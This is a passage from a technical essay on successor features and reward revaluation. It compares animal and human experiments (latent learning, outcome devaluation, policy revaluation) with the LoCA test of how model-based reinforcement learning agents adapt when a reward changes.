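The entries are positive and each row adds up to 5, as it should, but no valid transition probabilities could produce this table. A robot that starts in the hall has made one visit there. By the table's entries, its total visits to the hall would be 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3 if it then stays and 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 if it crosses. Any mixture of the two gives at least 2.6, but the table lists 2.5. Solving for the transition matrix gives a probability of 1.25 for crossing and −0.25 for staying.

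The table is wrong, but it is not a mistaken belief about the doorway in any ordinary sense. Nor is it a mistake about rewards. It adds a *fitting error*, which one can put into the identity as a separate term. Choose any transition matrix P′ and let

f = ψ′ − φ − γP′ψ′

be the amount by which the predictions break the Bellman equation for P′. Then, for all states at once,

V′ − V = ψ · (w′ − w) + γM(P′ − P)V′ + M(f · w′)

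This is exact for any learned ψ′, but the tester has to choose P′, and the table does not determine which one to use. With correct rewards, this robot values the kitchen at 4 when the true value is 6.25, an error of −2.25. If the tester chooses the possible world closest to the recovered probabilities, in which the robot changes rooms at every step, dynamics account for −2.63 and fitting for +0.38. If the tester instead assumes the robot knows the true dynamics, dynamics account for 0 and fitting for the whole −2.25. An ordinary successor-feature agent has no P′ of its own, unlike an agent that also stores a one-step model, such as the agent in Russek and colleagues' mazes that rebuilds its successor representation.

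Calling every such error an error about dynamics would not usefully describe what this robot knows. That reading has some support for linear methods. *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (2019) cites a 2008 result that a particular solution for the values is the same as the solution of a linear model of the transitions. But the numbers in a linear model need not be valid probabilities, and here the tester would have to say that the robot believes it has a 125 percent chance of crossing. For forward-backward representations, Di Ventura and colleagues keep a separate term for a related mismatch, the factorization defect, which is the part of the true visits that the product of F and B fails to capture.

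Fitting errors also limit the Bellman equation's use as a test. A violation proves that something is wrong with the predictions, but *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that the size of the violation, known as the Bellman error, is only loosely related to the value error. In the robot's table, the values break the equation under the true dynamics and rewards by +0.9 in the hall and −0.9 in the kitchen. These two errors cancel over the visits from the hall, so the robot's value for the hall is exactly right. Conversely, a robot whose values were all too high by 5 would break the equation by only 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 in each room.

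### When the attribution is clean

If the policy and the features are the same on both sides, a tester can still attribute errors without knowing ψ, because four numbers are enough to calculate all three terms. At the revolving door, the tester would send the agent through many times and record where it comes out.

1. The agent's own value is 5.6.
2. Multiplying its predictions by the intended weights gives 8.
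3. Scoring the recorded runs with the agent's weights gives an average of 5.
4. Scoring the same runs with the intended rewards also gives an average of 5.

The occupancies alone account for 8 − 5 = 3 of the 0.6, the weights alone for 5 − 5 = 0, and the interaction for the remaining 0.6 − 3 − 0 = −2.4. Like the earlier tests of ψ and w, this calculation requires data from the new conditions and correct rewards.

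If the features can't express the intended reward, the error has one more term, M(φ · w − r), where w is now the best available set of weights. For the robot whose only feature is dirt, the best weight is 0.6. Even with perfect predictions, the robot values the hall at 4.5 instead of 2.5. The extra 2 is an error of objective that better weights can't remove.

The division into two parts is unique when one of them is accurate, because the interaction is then zero and the order of correction doesn't matter. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this. The researchers compared versions of one agent on a task where a simulated walker has to stand up. In all versions, the predicted rewards rose with the returns that trajectories earned. In the version that learned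 from raw images, the predicted values followed the returns much less closely, and the researchers concluded that the fault was mainly in the successor features. That conclusion is reasonable, but predicted rewards can rank trajectories correctly and still be wrong in size, so some interaction may remain.

The interaction is also negligible when both errors are small, because it is a product of the two. If the agent at the revolving door had learned occupancies of 0.53 and 0.47 and weights of 9.6 and 0.4, its errors would be a tenth as large. The terms would be 0.3, 0 and −0.024, and the blame for the occupancies would be 0.3 or 0.276, depending on the order. Similarly, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the lemma's usual upper bound is the best linear approximation for small errors and becomes looser as the errors grow.

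However, off-distribution errors are often large, and a new environment can easily change both the rewards and the dynamics. A tester can still establish that both the world knowledge and the objective are wrong, and can measure the effect of each error alone, but how much of their interaction to attribute to each is a matter of convention.

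## Reward-change experiments on animals and people

An experimenter can avoid the interaction by changing only one of the two parts. Suppose an animal knows its surroundings well, and only its desire for the food there changes. Its predictions should stay correct, so any new error in its values should come from the reward weights. Psychologists began running such experiments on rats in the 1920s, to find out whether a rat in a maze has learned the layout or only a series of turns. They could not read a rat's ψ or w, so they had to infer from its behaviour what it had stored.

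### Mazes without food

Hugh Blodgett in 1929, and Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik in 1930, let rats explore a maze with no food in it. The rats kept entering dead ends and showed no apparent progress, according to *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026). After 3 to 11 days, the experimenters put food at the goal. From then on, these rats had a significant advantage over rats that had found food from the start, without any prior exploration.

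A model-free learner learns nothing from wandering a maze without food, because all its values stay at zero. The rats must have stored something about the layout that they could use once a reward appeared. It could have been a successor representation or a one-step model of the maze, since a learner can combine either with new rewards. Latent learning is therefore good evidence that rats keep some knowledge of the world separate from rewards, but it does not show what form that knowledge takes.

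Later experiments found that how a rat explores also matters. Menezes and colleagues describe one by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze on five consecutive days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty spot where food would later be. Other rats explored for just as long, but the experimenters lifted them out from wherever they were. Both groups later learned the route to the food faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group did significantly better than the second.

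A successor representation can explain the difference. It stores how often the rat's own habits lead it from one place to another, and the first group's habits led to the right spot. Another possible explanation is that the first group came to like the spot before there was any food, because reaching it got them out of the maze.

Sutherland and Linggard ran a similar test in a pool, where rats had to find a platform hidden under the water. Some rats had earlier experience of the platform in the right place, some in the wrong place, and some had only swum in a different room. The first group easily did best. The wrong-place rats were slower at first than the third group, then quickly overtook them. The swimming times don't show whether the early delay came from an outdated prediction of where they would swim or an outdated idea of where the reward was. Their later lead suggests that they already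 knew something useful about the pool.

Menezes and colleagues tested the successor-representation account in simulation, with a network like the one Kulkarni and colleagues built. Their agents had 50 trials without reward, followed by 50 with a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploration had led to the future goal learned better than agents that had explored at random, headed for the wrong place or not explored at all. The researchers traced these differences to the successor representations the agents had formed before the reward appeared. But part of the advantage may come from the set-up. To imitate the time rats spend shut in the goal box, the researchers made some agents rehearse staying at the end point, which raises the number of visits they predict there.

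If rats store their knowledge as successor features, even the oldest of these experiments does not isolate the reward weights. Two rats can find the same food in the same maze and like it equally, yet value the first turn differently because they used to take different routes.

### Food that loses its value

Outcome devaluation lowers the value of a reward instead of adding a new one. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for pellets, then gave them the pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed less than rats that had not developed an aversion to the pellets, although pressing had never made them ill. Researchers usually infer that the rats still expected the lever to produce pellets (ψ stayed the same) but valued the pellets less (w changed).

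*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a version of the test that doesn't involve making the animal ill. The experimenters trained rats on two actions, one for grain pellets and the other for sucrose pellets. They then gave each rat an hour to eat as much as it liked of one food, up to 15 grams. Immediately afterwards, the rat could perform both actions for ten minutes, but neither produced any food. A rat that remembers which action earns which food should favour the action for the food it hasn't just eaten.

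Withholding the food during the test is essential. If a rat still received pellets for its actions, it could learn from each unwanted pellet to work less, and a model-free learner would also pass the test.

After the ten minutes, the experimenters offered the rats both foods and measured how much of each they ate. This tests w separately, and is the closest an experiment on rats comes to reading the weights directly. A rat that has just worked hard for sucrose but leaves it uneaten has failed to apply its weight on sucrose to its actions; the weight itself is not too high in any simple sense.

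Rats sometimes fail in this way, and the length of training makes a difference. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, reports an experiment on rats that had pressed a lever for 2, 8 or 16 days. For an hour before the test, the rats ate either ordinary chow or the food they had been earning. Only the rats with 8 days of training were sensitive to the devaluation. The groups were small, with 10 or 11 rats each, but the result makes it harder to infer an animal's objective from its choices, because a change of reward that clearly affects pressing after 8 days of training can leave it unchanged after 16.

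### Hunger, thirst and salt

Experimenters can also keep the food the same and change the animal's needs. Nobody designed a rat's rewards, so its reward weights can't be compared with an intended reward. The closest substitute is the food's value to the rat in its current condition.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, which should have made the solution more attractive. The rats worked harder for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. The same thing happens with hunger. Rats that learn to press for food when hungry do not press less when full, and rats that learn when full do not press more when hungry, until they have eaten the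 food in their new condition.

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine called this *incentive learning*. A rat knows which action brings the sucrose and needs water, but it still chooses its actions using the value it learned when it was hungry. This looks like an error in w, which one drink can correct.

One could also count the rat's thirst as part of its state. Drinking sucrose while hungry and drinking it while thirsty would then be different events, each with its own reward. No reward would have changed, but the rat would have entered a state in which it had never tasted sucrose. The error concerns reward under either description, but under the second the experiment tests the rat in a new state, so "changing only the reward" no longer describes it accurately.

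Other responses change before the animal tastes the outcome again. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats severely short of sodium, which they had never been before. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they could find out that salt now tasted good.

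Earlier experiments had found similar effects with flavours. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that drank a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. When they later became short of sodium, they sought out and drank the same liquid without salt, even if they had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

The salt experiments are the clearest example here of a prediction staying the same while a reward weight changes. The lever still signaled salt, and only salt's value to the rat had changed. The rat's bodily state seems to have set the new weight immediately.

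The lever in the salt experiment was a signal, and the rats did not have to press it to get anything. The thirsty rats, by contrast, had to work for their sucrose. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* draws this distinction between responses to signals, which follow the body's needs directly, and actions performed for their consequences, which do not. An animal may therefore have more than one set of reward weights, with different rules for updating them. An experimenter who watched a rat approach a signal could conclude that its objective was up to date, while another who watched the same rat press for food could conclude that it was not. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the two kinds of experiment used different appetites, and salt hunger may be a special case.)

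### Swapped rewards and swapped paths

Animals with a successor representation and animals with a one-step model should do equally well in all of these experiments. Momennejad and colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence for model-based learning in people was also consistent with both. Russek and colleagues note that even temporal-difference learning, the standard model-free method, can produce choices that look model-based if its input is a successor representation. In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments that could distinguish a successor representation from a one-step model by comparing changes of reward with changes that a successor representation should miss.

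In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games. Each game had two sequences of three pictures, which ended in different rewards. The players made no choices while watching and only labelled each picture as a face, a scene or an object, which showed that they were paying attention. Afterwards they marked on a sliding scale which of the two opening pictures they would rather start from.

In the second phase, every sequence began at its middle picture, so the players did not see the opening pictures. In eight of the games, the experimenters swapped the rewards at the ends. In another eight, they swapped the final pictures, so that each middle picture now led to the other ending and its reward. They changed nothing in the remaining four. Both swaps have the same effect on the true values, making the worse opening picture the better one by the same amount. The players then rated the opening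 pictures again.

The players' ratings moved further when the rewards had changed than when the paths had changed (t(57) = 2.89 in the preprint). The ratings still moved much more after a change of path than in the unchanged games (t(57) = 9.05), where they hardly moved. The players also took longer to answer after a change of path.

The players responded to both swaps, but unequally. Any mixture of a model-free and a model-based learner would have responded equally to both, and a successor representation alone would have missed the new paths completely. The researchers therefore proposed a hybrid, in which people combine a rating from a successor representation with one from a one-step model.

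Suppose the two endings are worth 10 and 1. The preference for the first opening picture is 9 before either swap and should be −9 afterwards, a shift of 18. The hybrid might weight the model-based rating by 0.6 and the other by 0.4. After a change of reward, both ratings shift by 18, and so does their combination. After a change of path, only the model-based rating shifts, so the combination shifts by 0.6 × 18 = 10.8.

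The hybrid fitted the results well, but a good fit was almost guaranteed in this experiment. The model has two adjustable numbers, the balance between its parts and an overall scale, and apart from the unchanged games there were only two averages to fit.

The second experiment was a harder test, because people made choices and faced one more kind of change. The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the right choices by the end of the first phase in at least one game. The remaining 88 guided a figure through the rooms of a castle. From the first room they could go to either of two others, each of which led to rooms with rewards. After 39 training trials, they had nine more that began in other rooms, where they could discover a change. A single trial from the first room then tested whether they would switch to the other room.

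One game changed a reward, and another changed which rooms an action could reach. In a third, called policy revaluation, a large new reward made a different action best in one of the middle rooms, as the new reward at X did for the agent with two doors. The fourth game did not require a switch to a different action.

The odds of switching were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. Switching did not differ significantly between transition and policy revaluation, and people switched more in all three conditions than in the game where no switch was needed. The hybrid model necessarily predicts equal performance after transition and policy revaluation, and people's choices were consistent with that.

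Policy revaluation is the most informative of these tests for diagnosis. The experimenters changed only a reward, which people can evidently learn about, but many participants still went through the wrong door. A tester who assumed that the error must lie in the reward weights because only a reward had changed would have been wrong.

### Slower learning about paths

People might plan with a one-step model but learn more slowly about paths than about rewards. They would then do worse after a change of path even without a successor representation. Momennejad and colleagues had two replies. The first was that people met the required standard on the middle pictures just as quickly after either swap, which suggests that they learned both changes equally well. This reply is weak because a person could meet the standard by noticing that a middle picture was now followed by more money, without learning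 which picture came in between.

The better reply comes from policy revaluation, where people have to learn only about a reward. Slow learning about paths should therefore not hurt their performance, but they did about as badly as when the path had changed.

A much larger experiment did not find this pattern. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at risky levels. Participants explored environments with ten states and four routes, set in either a virtual bar, where they collected glasses of a favourite drink, or a virtual apartment, where they collected hidden cash. The researchers expected risky drinkers to rely more on a successor representation, which would make their choices more habit-like.

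Each environment began with 24 learning trials. The experimenters forced the choices in the first four so that everyone travelled each route once. People then learned of a change through nine trials that started further along the routes. Five test trials from the beginning measured whether they switched routes.

The table shows the odds of a successful switch in one condition relative to another. The two experiments used different statistical models, so only the direction of each ratio is comparable.

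| Comparison | Momennejad and colleagues, castle | Musial and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward relative to transition | 2.2 | 25 |
| Policy relative to transition | 1.1, not significant | 20 |
| Policy relative to reward | 0.5 | 0.8, not significant |

In the newer experiment, people handled a policy revaluation about as well as an ordinary change of reward. This removes the main argument against slow learning about transitions as an explanation. A simulated model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions reproduced the main features of the results.

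It also creates a problem for the ordinary successor representation, which should fail policy revaluation. Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the worst route made up about 1 percent of choices in the relevant learning phase, and people who took it more often did no better at the test. The result therefore can't be explained by people having often tried that route while learning and so having predictions for it.

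Musial and colleagues propose instead that people store predictions for someone who picks every route equally often. The agent with two doors stored predictions of this kind when it had picked X and Y equally often, and it went left as soon as X became valuable. These predictions work reasonably well after any change of reward, but they don't account for a change of path. The four forced trials may have encouraged people to learn them. If so, the failure in the castle and the success here could both involve successor representations, learned under different policies.

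Several results favour this explanation over a slow model-based learner. A version that keeps only a few rewarding places fitted the choices of the low-risk drinkers in the apartment better, with an average score of 141.3 against 148.3 (lower is better), but the standard errors were nearly 6. Across all 520 people, after both models had gained a model-free component, the scores were 125.8 and 130.9. The researchers also devised the new models after seeing that none of their planned ones worked. And when they generated artificial data from the unequal-rates learner with a model-free component, their fitting procedure recovered its two learning rates only roughly, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.64 across the low-risk drinkers in the apartment. These limitations make the modest difference in fit weak evidence.

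Reaction times give some more support. The low-risk drinkers in the apartment took about 529 milliseconds after a change of path, compared with 576 after a change of reward. Someone working out the new path step by step should not have been faster. Momennejad and colleagues had found the opposite, and suggested that people might use the slower model-based method when they needed it. People may have planned this way in that experiment, which had six states, but not in the apartment, where ten states made planning harder.

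Showing people the new path in more trials would be a decisive test of whether they are learning slowly or using an outdated successor representation. Slow learners would eventually stop making the mistake, but people with an outdated representation would keep making it until they next started from the beginning.

Both explanations attribute the failure after a change of path to an error of world knowledge, but they differ in what the person knows. The slow learner has not properly learned where the middle room now leads. The person with the successor representation may know this well and could say so if asked, but has not connected it to the first door.

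### Replay, uncertainty and remembered episodes

Replay could also explain why people partly succeed after a change of path. Between the second phase and the test, they might rehearse what they have seen and so update some of their stored predictions. Russek and colleagues' agents needed plenty of replay to pass every test, so a moderate amount could produce results like those of the castle experiment. Momennejad and colleagues regard replay as one way to build their hybrid, and they call the choice between the versions speculative. A longer pause before the test should help people who rehearse and make little difference to people who plan when they choose.

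Another possibility is a successor representation that tracks its own uncertainty with a statistical method called a Kalman filter. Along with its predictions, it stores how their errors tend to occur together. If the predictions from the first door and from the middle room have usually been right or wrong together, then finding an error in the middle room's predictions also lowers the learner's confidence in the first door's row and shifts that row. The learner therefore adapts partly to a new path without planning or replay.

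The apartment results count against all of these ideas. Low-risk drinkers were no more likely to switch after a change of path than when they should have stayed. Musial and colleagues conclude that this does not fit a hybrid with a one-step model, a hybrid with replay, or a probabilistic successor representation of this kind, because each should bring some success. But across all 520 people, participants switched more often after a change of path than they did by mistake, so the evidence for complete failure comes from the low-risk drinkers, who were a quarter of the sample.

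*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reproduces the pattern from the first picture experiment with a model of quite different design. The model keeps a record of individual moments. Each entry holds the stimulus, the outcome and a *context*, a running blend of recent events. When a picture appears, the model compares it and the current context with every entry, then averages the entries, weighting closer matches more heavily. The retrieved average feeds back into the context, so one memory can lead to the next.

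This rival is the most troubling one for a diagnosis based on ψ and w. Such a learner has no table of future visits and no separate list of rewards. If it still responds more to changed rewards than to changed paths, the same pattern in a person can't prove that the person stores future visits and rewards separately. It would only show that some kinds of new information are easier to retrieve at the right moment.

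People may also rely on different learning methods in different settings. In the bar, both risky and low-risk drinkers showed a smaller difference between their responses to changed rewards and to changed paths than people did in the apartment, and model-free values had more influence in the fitted models. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, risky drinkers did not rely more on a successor representation in either setting. People collected drinks in the bar and cash in the apartment, so it's hard to say whether the rewards or the surroundings caused the shift. But someone who relies on stored values in a familiar bar may ignore a changed reward even if their predictions and weights are correct. The error would then be in the stored value, which isn't divided into predictions and weights that could be checked separately.

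### How people build up their predictions

All of these experiments infer predictions from choices, which also depend on rewards. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* avoids this by measuring reaction times, since people respond faster to stimuli they expect. The researchers analysed data from 535 people who each identified 1,500 stimuli in a row by pressing keys. A random walk through a network determined the order of the stimuli. Because there were no rewards and participants could not influence what came next, neither their objective nor their policy could distort the predictions, whereas either can in a maze.

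Recency had the strongest influence on reaction times. People expected whatever had appeared often in the last few moments, regardless of what was on the screen now. Recency alone explained the reaction times better than a successor representation alone. A combination of the two explained them best, better than either recency alone or recency combined with one-step predictions.

The researchers also asked how people learn to predict further ahead. The temporal-difference rule that most models assume passes information back one step at a time. After seeing A, B and C in a row, a learner using this rule improves its prediction from B, but has to see A lead to B again before its prediction from A improves. A learner with an *eligibility trace* keeps a fading record of where it has just been, so its prediction from A changes as soon as C appears. A parameter λ (lambda) sets the balance between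 the two types of learning, from 0 for the first to 1 for the second. The average estimates of λ were 0.75, 0.64 and 0.79 in the three kinds of network the researchers used.

They also found a more direct sign, which is that people responded about 30 milliseconds faster to a stimulus if it had come two steps after an earlier one, as would be expected from a trace. They searched in a similar way for effects of step-by-step learning and found none, but they do not rule out such learning.

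Either method would leave people with an outdated prediction for the first door after a revaluation, because the second phase never begins there and the door is not in their recent record. With step-by-step learning, people could correct the prediction by going through the door once and reaching the middle room, whose prediction is already up to date. With traces alone, they would have to follow the whole route to its new end.

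Traces could also help explain the drinkers' success at policy revaluation. A trace can record a whole route in one trip, whereas step-by-step learning can't build a full set of predictions from a single trip along each of four routes. Musial and colleagues mention this as one way people might have formed a map of all the routes during the forced trials.

### From switching to the size of an error

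In the castle, each person either switched doors or did not. This shows whether new information about a reward or a path affected the first choice, and so which stored quantities people update without retracing their steps. It shows much less about errors, because a person who undervalues a door by €5 and one who undervalues it by €30 may both pick the wrong one. In each game, the experimenters changed either a reward or a path after checking that people had learned the original version, so nobody had to deal with faults in both at once.

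Musial and colleagues came closer to measuring value error, because they asked people at the end of each condition how much reward each first choice would bring. They used the answers as a second check on whether people had adapted, and the main results were similar.

Suppose a first choice now leads to €45 by the best route, but someone values it at €15, an error of −€30. This person may know about the €45 but expect to end up at an old location that pays €15. Someone else may expect to reach the right location but believe that it pays €15. Both value the first choice at €15 and choose the same wrong route.

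An experimenter could separate the two kinds of error by also asking participants where they expect to end up and how much reward each place gives. Multiplying the expected destinations by the true rewards, and the true destinations by the reported rewards, gives the remaining numbers needed to divide an error between the two. With people, though, the order of the questions would matter. Asking someone where a route ends may prompt them to think it through for the first time, which would correct their prediction before the experimenter had measured its effect on the value they give the route.

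## Reward-change tests on artificial agents

Researchers can switch off an artificial agent's learning and read its predictions, so asking where it expects to end up does not prompt it to think again. They can also let it train for as long as it needs, so that slow learning is not mistaken for missing knowledge. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, modelled on experiments with people and rodents, uses both advantages.

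### Two goals and a one-way passage

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues use a three-stage test with two goals at opposite ends of a simulated world. Each run ends when the agent reaches either goal, and only that final step earns a reward.

1. The agent trains all over the world until its learning has settled. Reaching the first goal earns 4 and reaching the second earns 2.
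2. The reward at the first goal falls to 1. The agent now starts every run close to that goal, behind a one-way passage, so it can learn about the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the world.
3. The agent goes back to training in the rest of the world. At regular intervals, the researchers switch off its learning, start it about halfway between the goals, and see whether it goes to the second one.

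The dynamics stay the same throughout. In the simplest version, a grid of 25 by 4 squares with γ = 0.97, twice the reward is worth up to 22 extra steps. The best route from almost every square therefore switches from the first goal to the second when the reward changes. An agent has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about places it has not visited since to pass the test.

A successor-feature agent that had stored only its latest policy would fail the LoCA test. Suppose it stands in a corridor, ten steps from each goal, and always walked to the first goal in training. Its successor features for a step towards the second goal predict that it will then turn round and reach the first goal, two steps later than if it had gone there directly. Once its weights include the first goal's new reward of 1, it values a step towards the first goal at 0.76 and a step towards the second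 at 0.72, so it heads for the first. Walking all the way to the second goal would be worth 1.52. For this agent, LoCA is a policy revaluation, like the rise of X to 10 in the maze with two doors.

### Scores for planners and model-free learners

Van Seijen and colleagues score an agent by its *regret*. At each check, they take the share of runs that did not reach the second goal in time, multiply it by the number of training steps between checks, and add up the results. An agent that failed every run for 14,920 steps and never failed again would have a regret of 14.92 thousand.

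The table shows regret, in thousands, for agents that went through the first two stages and for agents that started the new task from scratch.

| Learner | Regret from nothing | Regret after the first two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7.29 | 0 |
| Planner with a tenth of the learning rate | 78.79 | 0 |
| Planner that updates only its current state | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

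The planner is model-based and recomputes all its values at every step, while Sarsa and Q-learning are model-free. Sarsa does better than Q-learning here because it uses a long eligibility trace. The most useful comparison is with the slow planner, which takes far longer than Sarsa to learn the new task from scratch but still passes LoCA perfectly, so slow learning alone does not make a model-based agent fail the test.

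The researchers also tested agents whose models predict further ahead. After the task changed, regret was 1.68 for a model that predicted one step ahead, 24.87 for two steps and 34.77 for five. When the agents learned from scratch, the order was reversed, with regrets of 42.98, 40.25 and 34.51. Longer predictions helped the agents learn a single task but hurt them when it changed, because such predictions depend more on the agent's earlier behavior. The successor representation predicts even further ahead, but it can replace individual rewards, unlike these models, which store the rewards of several steps as a single sum.

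The researchers then tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned neural-network model and had the best results on Atari video games at the time. They used Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The first goal was to reach the top, and the second was to nearly stop at the bottom. Near the top, every action pushed the cart to the right, which served as the one-way passage. MuZero's regret was 2.24 with the best settings and up to 6.12 with others, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa, a model-free learner, and 0 for the planner. MuZero did clearly worse than the planner even though Mountain Car is a much simpler problem than the Atari games.

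It is hard to say how far short an agent falls. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that once an agent can train everywhere again, almost any method will improve, and a good feature map or better exploration will speed up the improvement. They therefore read a regret above 0 only as a failure and ignore its size. In their own version of the test, they measure the agent's average return during the second stage, while the agent is still confined, and compare it with the best possible return. An agent passes if it comes close to the best return both before and after the change. They do not judge an agent that never learned the original task.

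### Four ways to fail after a reward change

Wan and colleagues first compared three small planners on the grid, where a quarter of moves now went in a random direction. All three did about equally well before the reward changed, but only one adapted to the change.

The planner that adapted to the change updated the value of one randomly chosen state at every step. An otherwise identical planner updated only the state it was in. During the second stage it was always near the first goal, so its values everywhere else still reflected the old reward of 4. Its model could supply the correct transitions and rewards, but the planner never used them to recompute those values. Wan and colleagues call this the first failure mode and think it is part of MuZero's problem. MuZero saves value targets along with its past experience and later trains on them. The targets for places outside the passage stay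 as they were before the change, however often MuZero replays them.

The third planner chose its updates at random, like the successful one, but used a model that predicted two steps ahead. It had learned these predictions while walking to the first goal, so they described what would happen if it kept heading there. The second failure mode is relying on predictions tied to an old policy.

Returns alone would have misrepresented how well these agents adapted. After the change, Sarsa collected more reward than either of the failing planners, although it had adapted no better. It kept walking to the first goal and earned a reward of 1 each time, while those planners mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

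The other two failure modes appeared in PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model of the world from camera images. Each agent steered a two-bar arm and earned reward for every step that the arm's tip rested on one of two targets. Both train their models on samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. The researchers tested each agent with two kinds of buffer. The first kept all past experience. The second was emptied when the reward changed and refilled with 50 runs of random actions, which gave the agent an unfair hint that something had happened. Neither agent adapted to the new reward with either buffer.

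To find out why, Wan and colleagues plotted the reward that each agent's model predicted for every position of the arm. With the full buffer, the predicted reward at the first target was too high because the model was still training on data from before the change. This interference from old data is the third failure mode. With the emptied buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the right reward at the first target but completely wrong ones elsewhere. Since the change, the agent had collected data only from the area around that target, and neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train only on new data. This fourth failure mode is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

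Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, repeated the experiment and measured the interference. With a large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the first target. This is the average of the old reward, 4, and the new reward, 1, which a regression would return from equal numbers of old and new samples. The second target is worth 2, so even a perfect planner with this reward model would go to the first. By the same arithmetic, the new samples have to outnumber the old ones by more than two to one before the prediction drops below 2.

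A smaller buffer discards old samples sooner, but it also loses the samples from everywhere else. Wan and colleagues tried many buffer sizes on a neural-network version of Dyna, a method that uses a learned model to make extra value updates between real steps. No size let the agent adapt properly, and if its model trained for long enough, the model forgot the reward at the second goal entirely. A simpler Dyna agent that used linear functions of features did adapt. Each feature was active in only a small part of the world, so learning about one goal barely affected the other.

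### What the predicted rewards reveal

Only a reward changed in these experiments, and in the cases of interference and forgetting the error was in the learned rewards, as a tester might expect. Both are errors of objective as defined here, although it would be odd to describe DreamerV2 as having the wrong goal when it had forgotten what the second target was worth. Forgetting also causes an error far from the change, so a tester who checked the predicted reward only at the first target would have found nothing wrong.

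The planner that updated only its current state had a model good enough to pass the test, but it failed because its stored values were out of date. A tester could detect this by recomputing the values from the agent's own model and comparing them with the stored ones. This kind of error is not one of world knowledge or objective, and is closer to the fitting errors that break the Bellman equation.

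In the planner with two-step predictions, the policy was the outdated part. Much the same may have been true of the people who chose the wrong door in the castle after a distant reward changed. An agent can therefore keep heading to the first goal because of old values, old habits or a bad reward model. Wan and colleagues could tell these causes apart because they had built the small planners themselves and could plot the larger agents' predictions.

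### Repairing the reward model

If the plots identified the fault correctly, an agent with a better reward model should pass. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested this by changing which samples the agent's replay buffer discards. When a new sample arrives and the buffer already holds enough from the same neighbourhood, it drops the oldest of those and keeps its samples from elsewhere. The agent learns which states are neighbours from an early period of random movement, by training a network to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other.

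With this buffer, the neural-network Dyna agent came close to the best possible return after the change, both in Mountain Car and on a small grid that it saw as an image. In Mountain Car it needed only about 30,000 samples, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. On the small grid, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers almost succeeded for a while, because new samples had begun to outnumber old ones near the first goal and the buffers still held some samples from everywhere else. As the samples from elsewhere disappeared, performance fell again. Someone who tested these agents only at their peak would have concluded that they could adapt.

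PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed with local forgetting, and DreamerV2's predicted reward at the first target fell to about 1. These agents train on sequences of steps, so deleting single samples is awkward. The researchers instead erased the outdated rewards from the stored sequences and kept the images and actions, so the agents could keep learning dynamics from old runs without learning the outdated rewards. This applies the idea of relearning only the relevant module to the data. It works because the researchers knew that only rewards would change. They note that if the dynamics changed too, the agent would have to keep relearning which states are close together. The arm also needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require longer plans.

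Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model instead of the buffer. Their agent groups states by reward, and every run produced three groups: the first goal, the second goal and everywhere else. Of the two versions, the one that needs fewer computing resources has a single network shared by all groups, with a separate output for predicting each group's reward. When a reward does not fit anything the agent has seen, the agent identifies the reward's group, discards that group's old samples and retrains only that group's output, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

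Agents of this kind also came close to the best return after the change, and they got there much faster than agents with local forgetting. They correctly predicted rewards of about 1 and 2 at the two goals. This version needed about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent, while the version with three complete models needed three times as much.

The agent does a simple kind of diagnosis when it detects a surprising reward and selects which part of its model to retrain. But its designers decided in advance that the fault would be in a reward output. The results were similar in a harder test, where the rewards were noisy and, after the change, actions near the first goal failed 20 percent of the time. An agent that freezes everything except a reward output can't learn about the failing actions, so its success suggests that the failures made little difference to the choice between the goals.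 A test of whether an agent can tell the two kinds of change apart would need a change in dynamics that matters as much as the change in reward.

### Newer agents that learn world models

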